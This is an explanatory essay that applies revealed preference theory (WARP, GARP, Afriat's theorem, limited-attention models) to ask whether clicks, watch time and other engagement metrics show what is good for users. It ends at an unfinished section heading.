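# Engagement as Revealed Preference: Whether Clicks and Watch Time Show What Is Good for Users

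## What revealed preference claims and what engagement metrics record

In economics, revealed preference means inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of food and takes one, an economist using this approach ranks that basket above the other for her, without asking her or guessing at her feelings. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 as a new footing for the theory of consumer demand, and it has since spread well beyond shopping. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson’s Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, found some 22,200 works on Google Scholar that used the phrase between 2005 and early 2018.

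Engagement is the recorded use of a digital service, such as clicks, watch time, session length, likes and return visits. Companies that run feeds, video sites and AI assistants use these records to decide what to show people and how a product should respond. A common defence of this practice, in the form of an economic argument, is that people click on what they want and that getting what they want is good for them. "Good for them" refers to welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person, whatever theory one uses to measure it. Samuelson's theory of revealed preference supports less of this defence than its name suggests.

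### Why Samuelson wanted to do without utility

Late nineteenth-century economists, especially British ones, held that consumers bought whichever basket of goods gave them the most pleasure, which they called utility. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, illustrates the idea with one basket worth 20 units of utility and another worth 25. These economists took such numbers to be real quantities, but they could observe utility only through introspection, which by the early twentieth century no longer counted as scientific observation.

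Vilfredo Pareto, and after him John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, responded by keeping the order and dropping the quantities. On their account, only the consumer's ranking of the second basket above the first matters, so the numbers 20 and 25 could just as well be 1 and 700. The ranking was still something in the consumer's head. Hicks and Allen still assumed that people act on real mental evaluations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

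Samuelson thought that his predecessors had only partly removed utility from their theory of demand, and wrote that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". The theory assumed, roughly, that the more of one good a person has already given up, the more of the other she needs in exchange for the next unit. At the start of his 1938 paper, Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except because it leads to plausible demand curves. If that is the only reason, the theory explains demand by assuming what it needs to get demand right. If the reason is that people can feel the trade-off in themselves, the theory still relies on the introspection it was supposed to replace.

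His remedy was to put the restrictions on purchases, which anyone can observe. The main restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), under which a person who chooses x when y is available does not choose y in another situation where x is available.

Suppose that in the first week an apple costs $1 and an orange $2, and a shopper spends $10 on basket X, which holds four apples and three oranges. She could have bought basket Y, with six apples and one orange, for $8, so she has revealed a preference for X over Y. In the second week the price of an orange rises to $4. Basket X now costs $16 and basket Y costs $10, and she spends her $10 on Y. This is consistent with WARP because she could not afford X. Suppose instead that in the second week apples cost $2 and oranges $1, so that Y costs $13 and X costs $11. If she buys Y, she violates the axiom, because she could have bought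 X, which she had already revealed she preferred.

The example depends on knowing what she turned down. Prices and her budget determine her menu, the set of options she can choose from, and without knowing the menu we could infer nothing about Y from her purchase. It also depends on her tastes staying the same between the two weeks. A violation may mean that she is inconsistent, or only that she now likes oranges less.

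By 1948 Samuelson's aim had shifted. He wrote that the consumer "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided there was a consistent one. Wong (1978), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, describes the 1938 paper as an attempt to dispense with utility and the 1948 paper as a method for using purchases to draw a consumer's indifference map, which Hicks and Allen had worked with. Hendrik Houthakker proved in 1950 that a strengthened version of the axiom has the same implications for demand as the theory of ranked preferences. Later work by Sydney Afriat turned the idea into a test (the generalised axiom, or GARP) that an economist can run on a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, observes that a programme intended to eliminate preferences had become a set of tools for deriving them from choices.

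### Three claims under one name

People who appeal to revealed preference may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that a person chooses as if she ranked the options and took the highest one available. The psychological claim is that the ranking is a state of mind that causes her choices. The welfare claim is that she is better off when she gets an option that is higher in the ranking.

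Samuelson's theory of demand needs only the descriptive claim. To predict how much fruit a shopper will buy when prices change, an economist has to know that her purchases follow a stable pattern and what that pattern is. WARP does not require that she enjoy the fruit or benefit from it, and a person who always bought whatever harmed her most could satisfy the axiom. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* calls the preference that choices reveal an "as if" preference, which need not be the chooser's true one.

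Philosophers and economists still argue over the psychological claim. Dietrich and List describe two sides. Behaviourists hold that preferences merely redescribe behaviour, while mentalists hold that preferences are real phenomena that, like electrons, nobody observes directly. Dietrich and List are mentalists, as are most philosophers who write on the question, for two reasons that Beck reviews. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream, an observer who doesn't know this may wrongly infer that he likes wasabi by the spoonful and expect him to eat it again. The observer can infer Sam's preference from his choice only by also knowing what he thought he was doing. The second reason is that economists often cite preferences to explain choices. If a person's preference for the vegetarian dish is just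 her choosing it, the preference can't explain why she chose it.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends behaviourism against the charge that needing to know a person's beliefs makes it incoherent or pointless. Beck credits her with identifying generality as one advantage of the approach. If preferences are patterns in choice, economic theory can apply to people whatever goes on in their heads when they decide. Beck replies that a mentalist theory can be equally general if it defines mental states by their causal roles and leaves their inner workings open. The dispute matters for engagement because of what companies say about their users. A company can predict that a viewer will keep watching without any account of her mind, but it needs one to say that she keeps watching because she wants to.

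Beck divides the subject differently, into a research programme that began in 1938, a thesis about evidence (economists should consider only choices) and a thesis about what preferences are (patterns in choice and nothing more). One can accept all three without taking any position on whether people's choices are good for them.

The welfare claim seems to come partly from Samuelson's readers. Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, says that his goal in 1938 was to tell from a consumer's choices whether he or she was better off after a change in prices. The opening of the 1938 paper gives another motive, to rid demand theory of utility. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "better off" means only that the consumer now has a basket that ranks higher by his or her own choices, which is the descriptive claim. A reader who takes the phrase in its everyday sense will read it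 as a claim about welfare.

In that everyday sense, the welfare claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend this for all preferences, though several philosophers defend refined versions. The weak form is that preferences are good evidence of welfare, whatever welfare consists in. There is a decent case for it, since people usually know more about their own lives than an economist or a software company does, and anyone who overrules their choices needs a better source of information. A platform needs only the weak form to justify its metrics. Amartya Sen's objections from the 1970s are relevant to both forms.

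### What the metrics record

A platform's log is a list of timestamped events. A click means that someone using a certain account opened a certain item. Watch time is the length of playback, which analysts can add up for one video, one evening or the whole audience. Session length is the time between opening an app and the last activity in it, and a return visit is a new session after a gap. A like is a tap on a button, and so is a thumbs-up on an AI assistant's answer. The daily active user count is the number of accounts that open the service on a given day.

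Some of these measures are closer to a choice than others. A like records one account's response to one item. Daily active users is a count of many people, and a rise in it does not by itself show that any of them prefers one option to another. The logs also contain little about the alternatives. An economist can work out from prices and a budget which baskets Samuelson's shopper turned down, but a video site records, at best, the other thumbnails on the screen, not the book, phone call or sleep that the viewer passed up.

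A ranking system, the software that decides what appears in a feed and in what order, uses the log of past behaviour to predict how a user will respond to each item it could show. It estimates how likely she is to click, how long she will watch, and perhaps whether she will press "like" or come back tomorrow. It combines these estimates into a score, often a weighted sum, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Her response then goes into the log and helps correct later predictions.

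The metric a company chooses can reverse the order in which its system ranks videos. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on one video and a 20% chance of clicking on another. If she clicks, she would watch the first for two minutes on average and the second for ten. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, but ranking by expected watch time puts the second on top, because its expected watch time is two minutes and the first video's is one. Both rankings use the same forecasts of her behaviour, and those forecasts do not show which order is better for her.

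This machinery doesn't require the welfare claim or, strictly, even the descriptive claim, since an engineer can forecast clicks from any regularity in behaviour, including one that fits no ranking of options. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design*, argue that platforms nevertheless adopt the welfare claim from economics without stating it. In their reconstruction of YouTube's reasoning, the time a user spends on videos is the time she wants to spend on them, and that is what is best for her, so YouTube optimises for time spent. They point out that this reasoning is convenient because it makes what is best for the user coincide with what is best for the business.

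Sgarro and Ramachandran give the example of a man scrolling through his feed on X. He acts on a wish to see more, and the company evaluates only what he looks at and for how long. They list four things this evaluation misses. Scrolling may not be part of his own idea of a good life. His wish may rest on false beliefs, for instance about medicine, that then damage his health. His taste for opinions like his own may draw him into an echo chamber, harming other people as well as him. And the company has made the feed as engaging as it can, so it has partly created the preference it claims to serve.

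In their view, asking users how satisfied they are would not fix the problem, because contented or resigned people rate poor circumstances highly and people give little thought to frequent pop-up surveys. They instead propose a standard from Sen's work, based on what a person is able to do and be, and which of those possibilities she values after scrutiny. This is much harder to measure than watch time, and they offer no metric for it.

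The argument can be read as a claim about what companies believe, but then it is an inference from the metrics they use. A firm could maximise watch time because longer viewing sells more advertising, and have no opinion about anyone's welfare. The argument is better supported as an account of what a firm must assume when it defends the metric as a service to its users.

### From a logged event to an objective

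A viewer opens a video app at nine in the evening, meaning to watch for 30 minutes. Each video leads into the next, and she stops at eleven. The log contains the titles of the videos and 120 minutes of watch time, but not her plan to watch for 30, because she never told the app. By the usual metrics, the evening was a success, with four times the watch time she had planned.

That log supports the conclusion that the app should aim for more such evenings only if the logged events were choices, the choices reflected preferences, satisfying those preferences made the user better off, and the system should aim for that benefit. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

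Playback at a quarter past ten is an event, but it is a choice only if she was in some sense deciding to keep watching, with stopping as a real option, and had not merely left the next video running.

Even if she was choosing, her choices must be consistent to reveal a preference. She might stop after half an hour on some nights and after two hours on others, with the same videos on offer and the same work in the morning. Then she may have no single ranking of "stop" and "continue", or her ranking may depend on something the company did not record, such as how tired she was.

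Suppose a ranking does fit, and it puts continuing above stopping. One explanation is that the videos were better than she expected and she sensibly revised her plan, in which case the extra 90 minutes are good evidence that the evening went well for her. Another is that she kept giving in to an impulse she had hoped at nine o'clock to resist, and went to bed annoyed with herself. The log is the same in both cases. To draw a conclusion about her welfare, an analyst has to decide whether her plan or her continued watching should count, and needs a reason other than more watch time.

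Even if longer viewing correlated with somewhat higher welfare across a large number of people, it would not follow that a system should maximise watch time. The correlation would depend on the videos and habits that existed at the time of measurement, and a system that maximises watch time changes both. A company that treats two hours of viewing as the viewer's judgement of its videos also selected those videos, ordered them and started each one when the last ended.

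## Deciding whether a click or a minute watched is a choice

Economists describe a person's choices with a choice function, a rule that gives the one option she takes from each menu she could face. They write the option she takes from menu A as c(A). If she takes tea when she could have had coffee, then c({tea, coffee}) = tea.

A logged event counts as a value of this function only if the analyst knows the menu, the person is aware of the options on it, and she does something that selects one of them. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives an example in which the person is not aware of the options. A man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order. He ignores what is in the files and picks A because he likes the top of a pile better than the bottom. An observer wrongly concludes that he prefers candidate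 A to candidate B, when he was choosing between positions in the pile.

### Clicks, minutes, swipes and visits

A click on a page of search results comes closest to meeting these conditions. The search engine records which results it displayed and which one the person clicked, but not which others she noticed. She chooses a page after seeing only its title and a short extract. *User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010), a study from Google, therefore distinguishes a result's perceived relevance before the click from the searcher's satisfaction after it. The two are usually correlated, but an inaccurate extract can draw clicks to a page that disappoints everyone who opens it.

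When a service automatically starts the next video, the user performs no act of selection, so clicks stop being a useful sign of interest and companies commonly use watch time instead. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested this substitute in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, using data from the video platform Kuaishou. Even for videos that users had responded to with "hate", average watch time was well above zero and rose with the length of the video. The researchers suggest that people need time, perhaps ten seconds, to find out that they dislike something. Watch time also rose with length among videos that users had liked, shared or commented on, so a long video that someone mildly enjoys can get more watch time than a short one that she loves. Short videos also limit how much watch time can be recorded. A viewer who watches all of a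 30-second video may have wanted more, as *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) points out.

A company can partly correct for the length of its videos, but it is harder to tell whether the viewer was deciding anything. In *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper about YouTube Shorts, Google engineers Chang, Montazer and colleagues concede that a long watch may come from real enjoyment or from passive consumption. Researchers can test how much viewing depends on passivity by requiring people to act to keep watching. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports that disabling autoplay significantly reduced key measures of viewing among 76 Netflix users in the United States. The lead author, Brennan Schaffner, said in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that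 a five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to reconsider why they opened the service.

The experiment was small, and its participants were moderate to heavy users. It also does not show whether people wanted the minutes they no longer watched. Still, if people watch less when they have to press a button to continue, some of the minutes recorded with autoplay on are weak evidence of a choice.

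Companies draw the line between playback and choice in different places. Netflix used to count a household as having chosen a title once it had watched 70% of a film or of a single episode. In January 2020 it changed the threshold to two minutes, which it called "long enough to indicate the choice was intentional". According to Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020), the new measure was about 35% higher on average, and the number of households that "chose to watch" the series *Our Planet* rose from 33 million to 45 million without any change in viewers' behaviour.

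Since 31 March 2025, YouTube's public view count for Shorts has gone up whenever a Short starts to play, with no minimum watch time. Even a video that the user swipes past after an instant counts, as Tubefilter reported. YouTube kept the older measure under the name "engaged views", to show creators how many people "chose to continue watching", and still pays creators on that basis. That division seems sensible, but the older measure can't show that viewers were engaged, since a viewer can pass any time threshold by doing nothing.

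A swipe does require an act, but it is hard to tell what the viewer rejected and why. Chang and colleagues note that a short watch may mean that she disliked the video, was quickly satisfied by it, or was looking for something else. A swipe at the end of a video may mean only that the video was over.

Closing the app is also a way of choosing something outside it, but the log does not record what the user chose. She may have decided that she had seen enough, or her bus may have arrived. If her battery died, the session ended without any choice.

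A return visit has the opposite gap, since the log records what she chose but not what she passed up. The company may also have prompted the visit. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a roughly week-long Netflix experiment on about 2,000 members, in which push notifications, such as a reminder that a show had come out, strongly increased engagement. A reminder can help someone do what she already wanted, so a prompted visit may well be a choice. But she made that choice after the company had put one option in front of her, and it is weak evidence about any particular video she then sees.

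According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), some users now deliberately alter behaviour that designers used to regard as natural and unobtrusive, in order to influence what their feeds recommend. Someone might let a dull woodworking video run to the end because she wants more woodworking videos next week. Watching is then a real choice, but it reflects what she wants recommended later rather than her interest in that video.

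### What is missing from a feed's menu

A page of search results shows its options side by side, but a short-video feed shows one video at a time. The user can only compare the rest of the current video with what she expects to come next.

Her expectation depends on the feed. Suppose she would rate the current video 6 out of 10. If recent videos have averaged 7, she has good reason to swipe, and if they have averaged 4, she has good reason to stay. Her opinion of the video is the same in both cases, but a company that treats a swipe as a rejection and a full watch as an endorsement will record opposite verdicts because of the other videos it served her.

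The platform also chooses which videos to offer, and it updates the selection after each response. *WatchLens* (2026), a paper on a research platform for video experiments, includes a user study that isolates this influence. The researchers kept the interface, the main feed's policy and a pool of 1,000 popular short videos constant, and varied only the policy that supplied videos on the page where people watched. When that policy favoured similar videos, all four measures moved towards longer sessions, and total watch time changed most. The participants may have been choosing throughout, but they were offered different selections, and none of them chose between the two policies. The extra minutes therefore do not show that they preferred the policy that produced them.

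The order of options can determine which one a person chooses. Rubinstein and Salant discuss people who go through a list and take the first option that is good enough. If two videos would both satisfy such a person, she watches whichever comes first, so reversing the list changes her choice. An analyst who records which videos were on the list but not their order will think her inconsistent. Rubinstein and Salant advise including the order in the data whenever it can be observed, which a platform can always do because it set the order.

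Finally, in a feed, doing nothing can count as watching, whereas a customer in Samuelson's shop had to act to buy anything. The video plays, and on some services replays, until the user stops it. In the short-video data behind *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 21% of interactions had no watch time, while some lasted longer than the video. Watch time of twice a video's length could come from a delighted viewer or from a phone left unattended.

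### Correcting clicks for position

Where several options are on the screen, analysts can at least allow for the chance that a person never looked at some of them. Researchers on search engines have a standard model for this, the examination model. A person clicks a result only if she sees it and it appeals to her, so

click rate = chance of being seen × chance of a click once seen.

The last term is the item's appeal. Suppose 10% of users click item A in slot 1 and 6% click item B in slot 5, but 80% of users look at slot 1 and only 30% look at slot 5. Then A's appeal is 10/80, or 12.5%, and B's is 6/30, or 20%, so ranking them by raw clicks would wrongly put A first. If the engine swapped them, the model predicts that 16% of users would click B in slot 1 and under 4% would click A in slot 5.

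A click log does not contain the 80% and 30%, so they have to be estimated another way. The usual method is to show the same result in different slots. If B gets 16% of clicks in slot 1 and 6% in slot 5, its appeal has presumably stayed the same, so users must look at slot 5 about three-eighths as often as at slot 1. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) did this on a large scale by perturbing a major search engine's rankings, and compared four explanations of how clicks depend on position.

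Without such variation the model has no unique solution. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) argues generally that if each item only ever appears in one slot, an analyst can raise the estimates of its appeal and lower those of the slot's visibility, or the reverse, and predict exactly the same clicks. B's 6% could be 30% visibility times 20% appeal, or equally 60% times 10%, in which case B would rank below A. No correction can recover the appeal of something that nobody sees, so the method in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) requires that users have some chance of examining every rank.

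The model also simplifies how people read a page. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) adds trust bias, which makes people more likely to click a highly ranked result against their own preferences because they trust the search engine. Dividing by visibility does not remove those clicks, so it still overrates the top results. In *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, another study from Google, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues object that models hardly generalise to modern interfaces if they assume that attention depends only on position or that users read in a fixed order.

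An advertisement's appeal also varies from one search to the next. Srikant and colleagues looked at advertisements that a searcher had almost certainly seen, because she had clicked on another one further down. The click rate on these advertisements, relative to what they expected for those results, was 2.69 times as high when she had also clicked on one above. If an advertisement's appeal were fixed, the click above should have made no difference. Their explanation is that people type the same words for different purposes. Someone who searches for a camera to buy it finds all the advertisements relevant, while someone who only wants to read about the camera finds few of them relevant.

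So B's 20% is an average over people and purposes. It may be a better guide than raw clicks to what the engine should rank first, but it does not show that any one user would choose B over A. It also helps little with a feed that fills the screen with a single video, where we know which video was displayed but not whether the viewer was choosing it.

### Inferring a preference when attention is limited

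Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, start from the same problem but want to recover one person's ranking of the options. They assume that her ranking is stable and that she picks the best option she notices, though she may not notice every option available. Without a further assumption, her choices would reveal nothing about her ranking, because she might have noticed only the option she picked.

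They add one condition, which they call an attention filter. Removing an option she does not notice must not change which options she does notice. Someone who reads only the first page of search results satisfies this condition, because deleting a result from page two does not change the first page.

This is enough to infer a preference. Suppose she picks x from a menu, but picks something else when y is removed. Removing y must have changed what she notices, so she must have noticed y when it was there. She still picked x, so she prefers x to y. In symbols, x ranks above y if there is a menu T with c(T) = x and c(T without y) ≠ x. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, choices can reveal only these comparisons and those that follow from linking them (if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z).

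Consider a page with a recipe, a football clip and a news report, and a user who responds to its variations like this:

| Videos on the page | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Recipe, football, news | Recipe |
| Recipe, news | News |
| Recipe, football | Recipe |
| Football, news | Football |

Her choices violate WARP because she picks the recipe when all three items are on the page but the news when the football clip is removed. If we assume limited attention, we can still conclude that she prefers the recipe to the football clip. Removing the clip changed her choice, so she must have noticed it when she picked the recipe. We can't tell where the news ranks. She may like it best and have overlooked it when the football clip was there, or she may like it least and have missed the recipe when only those two were on the page.

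The football clip matters here even though she did not click it on the full page, so a platform has a reason to test removing items that look irrelevant. But a feed can easily break the attention filter. Suppose a user looks only at slots 1 and 3, and the platform removes the video in slot 2. The videos below move up, putting a new one in slot 3. Her choice may change as a result, and applying the rule would then wrongly imply that she preferred her original choice to a video she had never noticed. Leaving the slot blank would avoid this. Repeating the test on one person would be harder, because she would already have watched the recipe by the second showing. A platform could compare similar groups of users instead, but it would then learn about groups rather than individuals.

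The method also needs choice reversals. If a person's choices satisfy WARP perfectly, Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer nothing about her ranking. She may have compared everything and chosen consistently, or she may have noticed only what she took each time. Samuelson's theory appears to do better on the same data only because it assumes she considered the whole menu. To go further, an analyst needs a stronger assumption (for instance, that the person considers at least two options each time) or other evidence of what she noticed, such as eye-tracking.

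The table sets out the most that each kind of behaviour can reveal, leaving aside accidental taps and attempts to steer the feed.

| Behaviour | What the record leaves out | The most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Click on one of several items | Which other items she noticed | The item's title or image appealed to her more than the others she noticed |
| Click rate corrected for position | Any one person's comparison of two items | How often people who see the item click it |
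| Autoplayed minutes | An act that selects the video | She did not stop the video during those minutes |
| Swipe to the next video | What she expected to see next | She would rather take a chance on the next video than stay with this one |
| Closing the app | What she did instead, and whether she had to | She preferred stopping to continuing at that moment |
| Return visit | Her other options, and often the effect of a prompt | Opening the app appealed to her more than the alternatives she had in mind |
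| Changed click after the platform removes an item she had not clicked | Whether the removal also changed what else she noticed | She prefers the item she first clicked to the one removed, if the attention filter holds |

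## Testing whether engagement is consistent with any preference

Even if a user's activity consists of choices, and we know what she could have chosen instead, it reveals a preference only if a single ranking of the options fits all of those choices. WARP compares choices two at a time, so it misses contradictions that run through three or more choices when no two of them conflict. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) detects these too.

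### How the test works

For each occasion t, the analyst needs a list of prices, pₜ, and the quantities the person took, xₜ, which economists call her bundle. Write pₜ·xₛ for what the bundle from occasion s would have cost at the prices of occasion t. The test has four steps:

1. Compute pₜ·xₛ for every pair of occasions.
2. Wherever pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, record that she directly revealed a preference for xₜ over xₛ, since she could have afforded xₛ. If the inequality is strict, so is the preference, because xₛ would have left her something to spend.
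3. Link these comparisons into chains. If x₁ ranks above x₂ and x₂ above x₃, then x₁ ranks above x₃. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
4. Look for cycles. The data violate GARP if xₜ ranks above xₛ, directly or through a chain, and she also directly and strictly revealed a preference for xₛ over xₜ.

We could apply this to a free app by treating minutes as prices. Suppose that on day 1 an article takes 2 minutes and a clip takes 1, and a user reads 5 articles and watches 2 clips in 12 minutes. On day 2 the times are reversed, and she reads 2 articles and watches 5 clips, again in 12 minutes. Each bundle would have taken only 9 minutes on the other day. Her two choices contradict each other because on each day she passed up the other bundle, even though it would have left her 3 minutes for more of anything.

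That pair already violates WARP. The third step matters when there are more kinds of item. Say that articles, clips and songs take 1, 2 and 3 minutes on day 1, then 3, 1 and 2 minutes on day 2, then 2, 3 and 1 minutes on day 3. She takes 3 articles, 1 clip and 3 songs on the first day, 3, 3 and 1 on the second, and 1, 3 and 3 on the third. Her bundles would have cost the following numbers of minutes:

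| | Day 1's bundle | Day 2's bundle | Day 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At day 1's times | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| At day 2's times | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| At day 3's times | 12 | 16 | 14 |

No two days conflict, so WARP holds. But day 1's bundle ranks above day 2's, day 2's above day 3's, and day 3's above day 1's, so GARP fails.

Houthakker's strengthened axiom of 1950 already ruled out such cycles. But Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain that he and Samuelson assumed the researcher knows what a person would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Afriat showed what could be learned from a finite list of purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian named GARP, gave a clearer and complete proof of Afriat's result, and provided a fast algorithm for the test.

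### What Afriat proved

Any utility maximiser who always has a use for a little more will satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem adds the converse, that whenever the data satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as an equivalence between four claims:

- Some preference ranking fits the data, and near every bundle there is another that the person would like better.
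- The data satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of occasions.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the data.

The condition about nearby bundles rules out the trivial explanation that the person is indifferent between everything, which would be consistent with any behaviour.

In the third claim, uₜ is the utility she got on occasion t, and λₜ is the value of one more unit of budget, which here is a minute. For the first pair of days above, the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Each utility must be lower than the other, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

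If she instead chooses 6 articles and 3 clips on day 2, they still take 12 minutes, but they would have taken 15 on day 1, when she had 12. Day 2's bundle then ranks above day 1's, and nothing contradicts that ranking. The inequalities have a solution, with u₁ = 12, u₂ = 15 and both λs equal to 1, and Afriat's construction turns these numbers into a utility function. For a articles and c clips, her utility is the lower of 2a + c and a + 2c + 3. The bundles she chose score 12 on day 1 and 15 on day 2, the highest scores possible within her available time each day.

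Many other functions would fit these two days equally well. The theorem also implies that we can't use data of this kind to test whether utility is concave (roughly, whether each extra clip adds less than the last), because if any suitable function fits, a concave one does too.

### Prices, budgets and changing tastes

Minutes are an imperfect substitute for prices. A price can change while the good stays the same, but a two-minute clip is a different good from a one-minute clip. The time a viewer must spend on adverts before a video is closer to a price, since a platform can change it without changing the video.

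The time budget is a harder problem. The test assumes that a person's spending equals her budget, and *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) notes that this can be questionable even for money. In the earlier example of two days that contradicted each other, suppose the user had only 12 minutes before her bus on day 1. On day 2 she had two free hours, used the app for 12 minutes and spent the other 108 on something else. If we count those 108 minutes as part of what she chose on day 2, she could not have had that bundle on day 1, and the contradiction disappears. The app's log would be the same if she had had only 12 free minutes on day 2.

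Tastes can also change between choices, even within a single session, as when someone who has read five articles feels like watching clips. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) develops a revealed-preference test for a person whose utility function changes partway through the data, as can happen in online search. Allowing for a change makes the test more realistic but also easier to pass, and if tastes could change after every choice, any behaviour would pass.

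Two people sharing one account can also make its choices look inconsistent. If one read the articles on day 1 and the other watched the clips on day 2, each may still be consistent. Pooled choices satisfy GARP only if one utility function fits everyone in the pool. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) uses this fact to sort consumers into groups.

### When almost anyone would pass

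A pass means little if someone choosing at random would probably have passed too. Economists therefore report the test's power, usually measured as the chance that a person who spends her whole budget at random would violate GARP. In the two-day example, a violation requires more than 4 of a possible 6 articles on day 1 and more than 4 of a possible 6 clips on day 2. If we allow fractions of an item, a random chooser does each a third of the time, so she fails the test one time in nine.

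If the times needed for an article and for a clip stay the same from day to day, the test has zero power. Small changes in those times help only if each day's budget allows some bundles that the other day's does not. Engagement data may often fail to meet this condition, because session length can vary far more than the length of a typical item. Someone who has 12 minutes on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, with nearly the same times per item, cannot contradict herself whatever she picks. When each budget does allow bundles that the other excludes, modest variation in prices (here, times per item) can make the test more demanding, as Crawford and Tian (2026) found in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*.

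Their main result is that, for a fixed number of observations, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. A violation requires at least one bundle to be weighted towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion, and random spending over many goods is usually spread too evenly for that. In simulations based on the spread of grocery prices in Denver, over 95% of random behaviour passed with 10 observations and 11 goods. With 50 observations, it took about 20 goods to reach the same pass rate. A video service that treated each video as a separate good would have thousands of goods.

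The analyst can recover some power by grouping goods, for instance by assuming that a user's ranking of news videos does not depend on how much music she plays. With 24 goods and 10 observations, Crawford and Tian found that practically all random behaviour passed the ordinary test. When they divided the goods into six groups of four and required consistency within and across groups, at most 7% passed. But this stricter test also tests the grouping, so a user may fail only because the analyst chose the wrong groups.

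### How large a violation is

GARP gives a yes or no answer, so a small violation counts the same as a large one. In 1972 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how large the violations are. The analyst shrinks every budget by the same factor e when making comparisons, so that xₜ ranks directly above xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. The index is the largest e, between 0 and 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the two-day example, the rejected bundle would have taken 9 of the 12 minutes, so the index is 0.75. Her choices fit a consistent preference if we allow that she wasted up to a quarter of her time.

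For comparison, *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) applied the index to 38 long-term hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, sweets and admission to dances. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of different groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP, but eight of them had an index of at least 0.91 and the ninth had 0.81. Varian concluded that their behaviour was very close to optimising.

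*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. This can happen if one of the rejected bundles would have used exactly the whole budget, because the slightest shrinking of the budget removes that comparison. A high index can also be as uninformative as a pass when random choosers would score well too. One can correct pass rates for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass. If 90% of users pass and 89% of random choosers would, the difference is only one percentage point.

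### A test on YouTube comments

Few researchers seem to have run such tests on platform data. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, used data covering about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015, 25,000 channels and over 9 million users. Their test replaces prices with a cost of attention. In the theory of rational inattention, a person decides how much effort to put into learning about her situation, then takes the action that looks best given what she has learned.

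The "person" in the study is the whole group of users who interacted with one of YouTube's 18 video categories. The group may pay attention to whether a video is popular, meaning it had more than 10,000 views after one day. The group's action is one of six combinations of comment count (under 100, or at least 100) and sentiment (negative, neutral or positive, judged by likes minus dislikes), measured after two days.

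Hoiles and colleagues then looked for utility functions that met two conditions. First, no other action would have had a higher expected utility, given what a group's action implies about its beliefs. Second, swapping ways of paying attention between categories could not raise total expected utility. They compare this second condition to GARP.

Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed the test when the researchers left the form of the attention cost open. With the stricter cost formulas common in this literature, at most three passed. The categories that failed did so by small margins, so the researchers called commenting approximately rational in all 18. When they removed the attention cost from the model, every category passed, but the model's predictions became less accurate. The number of categories that pass therefore ranges from none to all 18, depending on the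 assumed attention cost, which nobody observed.

The paper also claims that the fitted utility functions predict commenting with 83% accuracy. It numbers the six actions from 1 to 6 and counts a prediction as accurate if it is off by no more than two. By that standard, 15 of the 18 predictions were accurate, but only five matched the exact action. Guessing action 3 every time would also have scored 15 on the paper's figures, and guessing action 4 every time would have scored 17.

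Its conclusion that users prefer to comment on popular videos is doubtful too. A video with more viewers is more likely to reach 100 comments even if those viewers have no particular preference for commenting on popular videos. In the same data, videos with more views had more comments but fewer comments per view.

### What a pass proves

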